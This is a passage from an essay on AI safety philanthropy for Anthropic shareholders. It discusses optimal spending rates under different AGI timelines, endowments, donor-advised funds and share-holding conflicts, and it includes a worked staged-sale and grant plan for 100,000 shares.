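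Trammell's result gives donors a good reason to talk to each other. The polarised outcome is only one of many possible in his game, and others leave both sides better off if each donor trusts the other to keep an agreement. A donor who expects AGI in 2050 could promise to fund the field after 2032 if those with shorter timelines pay for more of it now.

### What has changed since 2022

Soon after publishing, Cook hoped to redo the calculation with less money and shorter timelines, but no update seems to have appeared. The closest recent model covers a lab's decision, not a donor's. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines how a lab should divide its chips between faster progress, safety research and serving customers as AI takes off, and who should pay for the safety research. In the model, safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the danger, much as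 research does in Cook and Corlouer's equations. With the main budget, timing safety work by what customers pay for captures nearly all the gains of the joint plans tested. If labs behave that way, they will add to the safety research done without donors, which Cook and Corlouer left out.

Until someone reruns their model, a donor can at least check which way its inputs have moved.

| Input | 2022 | Late 2026 | Effect on the best spending rate |
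|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus median for AGI | 2040 | October 2032 | Up |
| Money for AI safety, present and expected | $4 billion | $40 billion to over $100 billion | Up |
| Growth of that money | 20%, falling to 8.5% | 10% to 30% a year on most views of Anthropic | Little change, or up |
| Price of influence | Rising steadily | Industry spends more against regulation, but lawmakers are easier to reach | Unclear |
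| Help from AI in safety research | Not in the model | Already useful for some tasks, and improving | Down |
| Capacity to use money | Fixed | Many more grantmakers, but funding may outgrow them | Down if funding grows faster |

The 30% in the medium case assumed a median about eight years away, and October 2032 is now only about six years away, so the shift in timelines alone raises the rate in that case from 12% to at least 30%. The effect of having more money is less clear. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder with ten times as much money should grant a much larger share each year, because it can aim directly for the steep part of the curve, but they didn't test 25 times as much. The strongest argument for spending more slowly is the prospect of cheap AI researchers. Cook and Corlouer suggested modeling it as a long warning period in which late spending works well, which would favor keeping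 a large reserve.

Together, the changes probably raise the best rate above the rerun's 8%. But 25% to 35% of $100 billion would be $25 billion to $35 billion a year, 16 to 22 times what the field receives now. Even if safety giving doubled every year, it wouldn't reach $25 billion until 2030, two years before the Metaculus median. So the field as a whole would reach the limit of what it can absorb well before spending reached these rates. Even 4%, the bottom of the rerun's range, would be two and a half times the giving in 2026.

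One Anthropic founder owns about $20 billion of shares at the offer price. If 17% of founders' wealth goes to good safety work, as guessed earlier, his safety budget is $3.4 billion. Granting 8% of that a year would come to about $270 million, and 30% to about $1 billion. The models describe the whole field's spending, so he should also look at what others give. If he thinks the field should spend $8 billion in 2027 and expects it to spend $3 billion, the gap is bigger than his safety budget, and under the models he should grant the whole budget at once. He couldn't do that well. Longview Philanthropy, with a staff of professional advisers, may direct about $350 million this year. To grant even 8% in 2027, he would need a team nearly the size of Longview's, and he can start hiring it before his shares unlock in May.

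## Spending down, endowing or selling in stages

A donor who has decided how much to grant this year still has to decide whether the money should ever run out, and what will keep her to the plan if she loses interest. Spending down means granting the whole fortune by a chosen date. Endowing means keeping the capital and granting part of what it earns. A donor can combine either with selling in stages, which means converting shares into cash or other investments on dates set in advance.

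### What the largest funders have promised

The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the problems that more capable AI will cause. It has not given a deadline for spending the money. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. At that pace the $25 billion would last until about 2051, almost two decades after the Metaculus median forecast for AGI. Safety grants would get only part of the money, because the $1 billion covers several programmes and AI resilience covers more than the safety of AI models.

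The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes the foundation the largest US charity, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Spending $1 billion a year would use 0.6% of the stake annually. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for a foundation this size.

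In 2025 the foundation granted about $41 million. Nearly all of it, $40.5 million, went to 208 community groups in what OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) describes as its first wave of grants. The total was low partly because the restructuring that gave the foundation access to large sums came only that autumn. The foundation has since said that it is well on its way to the $1 billion, that its team is still small, and that it is hiring for more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations. The 208 grants, made in December, averaged about $195,000 each. At that size it would need more than 5,000 grants to spend $1 billion, so its pace depends on whether the new staff can make much larger ones.

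Anthropic has published fewer terms for its Public Benefit Fund. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the company will put in 5% of its shares if stockholders approve, worth about $75 billion at the listing's fully diluted value. The board may add more shares as the company's value rises, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed the baseline for those additions. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* adds that there is no timetable for distributing the money and no published rule on who can receive it.

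The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it can pay groups of people directly as well as donate to charities. This structure also leaves Anthropic in control of the money. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts, so policy campaigners can't count on the fund. The only concrete example Anthropic has given of a use for the fund is the effect of AI on jobs. In June, four months before announcing the fund, Anthropic committed $200 million to that subject through a separate Economic Futures Research Fund, which will pay for trials and evaluations of public policies, according to Fortune (2026). Because that money is separate, it doesn't indicate how fast the new fund will pay.

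Alexander Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend faster, but he gave no rate or closing date. KSL quotes him as saying, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role." Coefficient Giving's recent grants are better evidence of faster spending than his statement, because its AI giving has roughly tripled in a year.

In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would give away about $200 billion over 20 years and close on 31 December 2045. Its original charter had allowed it to continue for decades after its founders' deaths. The deadline lets anyone check in 2030 or 2035 whether the foundation is on course, which nobody can do for the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment.

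### When to close, and when to endow

A deadline of the end of 2045 would suit an AI safety donor only if she held something like the slow view. A donor with the middle view might choose the end of 2032, which gives her six years if she starts in January 2027. She can grant a sixth of the fortune in the first year, a fifth of what remains in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on until she grants everything left in 2032. If the shares grow, her grants grow with them. The first-year rate of 17% is close to the 16% from the spending shortcut for that view when risk rises over time.

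She might pick the wrong date. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2032, she'll have nothing left for 2033, when safety work may matter most. She could always keep the date six years away and grant a sixth of what's left every year, but then the deadline would no longer force her to do anything. A workable compromise is to review the date every two years and move it only if someone who doesn't own lab shares agrees.

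Most American foundations are endowments. They held about $1 trillion when the law professor Brian Galle examined them in *Pay It Forward?* (2016), and nearly all had agreements that let managers spend only a small part of a gift each year. He argues that foundations learn more slowly when they make grants slowly, and that waiting moves money from years when charities are short of it to years when foundations will be rich. From more than 200,000 yearly records, he found that foundations' investments earned about twice as much as industry-funded studies had claimed. AI safety donors with lab shares are an extreme case, since their wealth has been growing far faster than they give it away.

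Galle accepts that charities should save for emergencies, but a charity that does so must be free to spend heavily when one comes, and a cap on yearly spending prevents that. In more than a dozen US states, the law presumes that managers have acted wrongly if they spend more than about 7% of an endowment in a year, and Galle found that such laws slowed spending. A donor who sets up a foundation for AI safety should therefore give its managers explicit power to spend the capital.

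Endowing makes sense for an institution that has to exist whenever AI arrives, such as a university institute. It is an expensive way to fund anything else. An endowment that pays 5% a year needs $4 million to fund one post at $200,000 a year. If there is an 11% chance each year that AI arrives and makes the money useless, the endowment would on average pay out less than half its original value before that happened. Endowments do better if money stays useful afterwards, which is why MacAskill's view is more favorable to them than Cook's.

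### Money that stops moving

The law sets no deadline for granting out the money in a donor-advised fund, so it can stay there indefinitely. Galle describes such an account as a small foundation without the usual rules. He notes that sponsors rarely refuse a donor's advice because they would lose future gifts, so the donor keeps control in practice.

Sponsors reply that money leaves these funds quickly. The National Philanthropic Trust, which runs such funds and publishes yearly statistics on all of them, puts grants at more than 20% of assets a year, at least four times the minimum for private foundations. A donor who granted 20% of her balance each year would pay out about half the original money in three years, ignoring growth. But the Trust's figure combines all accounts, and some grant almost everything they receive within months, while more than a third grant nothing in a typical year.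 It also counts transfers from one donor-advised fund to another, which don't reach a working charity until the second fund makes a grant.

Neither figure predicts what Anthropic staff will do. Their accounts are new, the sums are large for people their age, and the company match will add much more to many of the accounts. The donor can settle this for her own account with a standing instruction, for example to grant a quarter of the balance every January to groups she has already named.

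### Pledges that lapse and donors who change their minds

It is hard to tell when someone has given up on a promise that has no deadline. Since 2010, billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge have promised to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank that wants higher taxes on the rich, found in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) that fewer than half of the American signatories who had died had met the promise, and that many of the living ones were much richer than when they signed. Some of them do give but grew richer anyway because the stock market rose, and the living signatories still have time to meet the pledge. But a bequest that arrives after 2032 would be too late for a safety group that needs the money before then.

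The founders of Anthropic may give more quickly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that the "extreme peril" and promise of AI should make these donors feel more urgency than earlier generations did. That is a reasonable guess about people who work on the technology and worry about it, but there is little record yet to check it against, because the lock-up bars the founders from selling more of their shares until spring 2027.

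If a donor has a 5% chance each year of giving up on her plan, the chance that she is still following it is 86% after three years and 60% after ten. She can reduce this risk by moving shares out of her own name early.

Donors can also change their minds for good reasons. One Anthropic employee made a legally binding pledge of half their shares to 501(c)(3) charities, the most that the company would match. The employee later thought this might have been a mistake, because political gifts could be worth more than the tax relief and the match together. Such a donor would have done better to commit the money and set a deadline while leaving the recipients open. Very few legal forms allow that with full tax relief, so the donor would have to keep part of the money in an ordinary account and pay tax on it.

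### What holding shares does to a donor's judgement

On 30 November the price of Anthropic shares rose from $91.88 to $106.45, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investment article. The engineer's 100,000 shares gained about $1.5 million that day. Owning them gives her a reason to want Anthropic to do well, whatever she thinks about the speed of AI progress.

Her interest doesn't always conflict with safety. The shares rose on the day Anthropic postponed training its next model and Dario Amodei called for a legal speed limit on the release of frontier models. The German article also gives other reasons, including the shares' entry into widely tracked MSCI indices and rumours of strong November sales, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Rules strict enough to slow every lab would probably still cost shareholders a great deal.

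Nobody has measured this effect, but the best argument that it matters little comes from the same employee who regretted the pledge. The employee had argued inside Anthropic for steps that would cost it money, and hadn't noticed their shares affecting their willingness to do so. They thought that living and working among AI researchers distorted their judgement far more than money did. Colleagues with similar aims had also pledged much larger holdings, so the employee would want Anthropic to prosper for charity's sake even if they owned no shares. Someone replied that people often don't notice what influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take their word.

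A consequence of the third reason is that a donor who pledges her shares but doesn't sell them still wants the price to rise, because her charities will get more, even though she will no longer profit herself. Similarly, Moskovitz and Tuna gave up any profit from their Anthropic stake by transferring it to a nonprofit, but anyone the nonprofit funds has some interest in the stake's value until it is sold.

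Holding lab shares may affect a donor's grants more than the donor's own opinions. Staff with lab shares may avoid funding groups that campaign to pause AI development, and advisers who work for several such donors may stop recommending those groups to anyone. Groups that hope for the money may soften what they publish. Critics could describe a policy group funded mostly by Anthropic shareholders as Anthropic's lobby, even if the donors never asked for anything. One proposed remedy is for every safety group to publish how much of its income comes from people who still hold lab shares.

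Holding shares can make a donor more credible inside the company, because an employee who asks colleagues to accept a costly delay is more persuasive if she will lose money too. This rarely works outside the company, where many people assume that talk of dangerous AI is a form of advertising. An employee who wants to speak publicly about regulation therefore has a good reason to sell early, even if the break-even test favours holding.

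### A worked plan for 100,000 shares

All the inputs in this plan are illustrative, including the price, the expected returns, h, d and the weights on each view. The engineer has 100,000 shares at $83, worth $8.3 million, and has set aside half of them, worth $4.15 million, for AI safety. The plan starts on listing day, as though she had written it beforehand. It ignores tax, which she would mostly avoid by donating the shares directly. The price had reached about $120 by 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). At that price, all the dollar amounts would be about 45% higher.

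#### Release dates

She can sell 10,000 shares on 19 November 2026, 35,000 more after the annual results, and the other 55,000 from July, once her trading plan's waiting period is over.

Many of the engineer's colleagues will be able to sell on the same days. Only about 6% of Anthropic's shares were free to trade at the listing, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, so each sale moves the price more. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* quotes the strategist Michael Kramer on Cerebras, a chip company that listed in May. Its shares held near the offer price for months, then fell at the end of September as holders sold their released shares. Kramer didn't predict the same for Anthropic, and one company is weak evidence. The engineer has no good way to guess the best day, so she sells on the first day of each window.

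#### The break-even return under three views

The next step is to put her h and d into the break-even formula. The last two columns show how much good a dollar held for a year would do, compared with a dollar granted now, if the shares return 15% or 30%.

| View | h | d | Break-even return | Shares return 15% | Shares return 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25% | 20% | 67% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
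| Middle | 10% | 10% | 23% | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Slow | 3% | 0% | 3% | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| Her mix: a quarter, a half, a quarter | | | 25% | 0.92 | 1.04 |

To combine the views, she takes a weighted average of the fraction of its value a dollar keeps over the year, which is 0.60, 0.81 or 0.97 depending on the view. The average is 0.80, so the break-even return is 1 ÷ 0.80 − 1, or 25%. Averaging the three break-even returns instead would give 29%, which is too high.

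She has no strong opinion about Anthropic's price, so she uses 15%, and granting now comes out ahead. If she had used 30%, holding would come out only 4% ahead. Her salary and the rest of her savings already depend on Anthropic, and a 4% advantage based on a guess isn't enough for her to add to that dependence.

#### What to sell, grant and keep

She sells the first 10,000 shares for AI safety. Of the 35,000 released after the annual results, she sells 25,000 for safety and the other 10,000 for herself, to pay tax and have some savings outside Anthropic. In July she sells another 10,000 for safety. She keeps the last 5,000 safety shares, a tenth of the total, until January 2028 in case they do much better than she expects.

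| Date | Safety shares sold | Proceeds at $83 | Granted within three months | Added to reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 10,000 | $830,000 | $630,000 | $200,000 |
| After the annual results | 25,000 | $2,075,000 | $1,475,000 | $600,000 |
| July 2027 | 10,000 | $830,000 | $630,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | 45,000 | $3,735,000 | $2,735,000 | $1,000,000 |

She grants about two-thirds of the money in the first year. That is well above the rates in the spending models, but those rates apply to the whole field, which is spending too little. A donor with $4 million doesn't need to slow down to avoid crowding a field that receives $1.6 billion.

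She spends the November money on the grants that would suffer most from delay. She gives $300,000 to a group that will hire someone to vet grants, and $330,000 to a policy group that has to recruit in 2027 to matter in the 2028 elections. She spends the spring money on research and training groups that she looks into over the winter, which gives her a reason to start looking in November.

The reserve is invested in a mix that doesn't depend on AI companies. If it returns 6% a year, a dollar in it does 1.06 × 0.80, or about 0.85, as much good next year as a dollar granted today. Holding back $1 million for a year loses the equivalent of about $150,000 in grants, unless what she learns makes her later grants about 18% better. She accepts that loss on a quarter of the money, and part of the reserve lets her promise two groups a second year of salaries whatever happens to the share price. She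 keeps $200,000 of the reserve in her own account because a donor-advised fund couldn't use it for political gifts.

If she has pledged some of the 50,000 shares under Anthropic's match, she should give those first, without selling them. KSL reports that the company matches gifts with Class N stock. According to Financial Express, the Class N shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside the offering have resale restrictions. If the matching shares have similar restrictions, charities may have to wait longer for the company's money than for hers, so they shouldn't budget for both to arrive on the same date.

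#### What would change the plan

She writes down her conditions before the first sale. Conditions that depend on the share price have to go into the July trading plan, because she can't change the plan when news arrives. The other conditions can affect only money that is already out of Anthropic shares.

- If the price is $166 or more in July, she also sells the last 5,000 shares.
- If the price is $41.50 or less in July, she sells the 10,000 shares anyway and makes up the missing grant money from the reserve.
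- If Anthropic reports that Claude leads more than 40% of its AI research, she grants the whole reserve within three months. The company put that figure at 26% for August 2026.
- If a group hasn't hired anyone six months after a grant, its next payment goes to the next group on her list.
- If she makes no grants for a year, control of the reserve passes to a named friend who owns no lab shares and has two years to grant it.

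The threshold is 40%, rather than the 50% that Sarma and colleagues suggest as a warning sign, because choosing and paying grants takes months. An ordinary fall in the share price isn't on the list because the shares moved between $73.85 and about $123 in their first two weeks, and a plan that reacted to swings of that size would change every few days.

#### If the price halves or doubles before May

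If the price changes after her second sale and stays at the new level until July, the change affects only 15,000 of the safety shares, because she has already sold the other 35,000 for $2.9 million.

| Total for safety | Price halves to $41.50 | Price stays at $83 | Price doubles to $166 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged plan | $3.53 million | $4.15 million | $5.40 million |
| All 50,000 shares kept until July | $2.08 million | $4.15 million | $8.30 million |

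If the price halves, the July sale brings in $415,000 instead of $830,000. She still makes the $630,000 of grants by taking $215,000 from the reserve, which falls from $800,000 to $585,000. All the groups get what she planned for them, and the loss reduces the grants she hasn't chosen yet.

If the price doubles, she sells the last 15,000 shares for $2.49 million, about $1.7 million more than she had planned to need from the July sale. Her colleagues will be richer too, so many other donors may be funding ordinary research grants by the time she gives the money. She would do better to spend the extra on hiring grantmakers and training people. She would also have $2.9 million less than if she had kept all her shares, which is the outcome people remember when they call early sellers foolish.

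In the table, a doubling gains more than a halving loses, but at her expected return of 15% a year a doubling is also less likely, with a chance of about 37% against 63% for a halving. Equal odds would favour keeping the shares, but they imply an average gain of 25% in about five months. At her expected return, keeping everything until July would bring in about $170,000 more on average, or 4%. But most of the grants would come about six months later, and under her mix of views each dollar loses about 11% of its value in that time.

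### Common mistakes

Most mistakes in a plan like this leave traces that a donor or a friend can look for.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Counting a gift to a donor-advised fund as a grant | The balance has grown for a year and no charity has received anything |
| Taking r from the recent share price | Her expected return goes up after a good month and down after a bad one |
| Averaging break-even returns, or adding h to d | The answer changes when she works it out one dollar at a time |
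| Counting crowding twice, in d and again in η | She concludes that money given in 2029 will be almost worthless |
| Keeping the reserve in lab shares | The reserve and the next sale shrink on the same day |
| Promising grants in dollars from shares she hasn't sold | A group's budget changes with Anthropic's price |
| Moving a threshold once events have passed it | The written plan has a new number and no reason beside it |
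| Letting the shares choose the recipients | Her list contains no group that has criticised Anthropic |
| Leaving the decision until the shares are free | A trading window closes before she has filed a plan |

The last mistake, missing a window for filing a plan, is the easiest to make because nothing visible happens. Mint reports that these windows last only five days. If the engineer misses the one in May, her July sale moves to October. Under her mix of views, the three-month delay reduces the value of the $630,000 in grants she planned to make from that sale by about 5.5%, or about $35,000, not counting any change in the share price.
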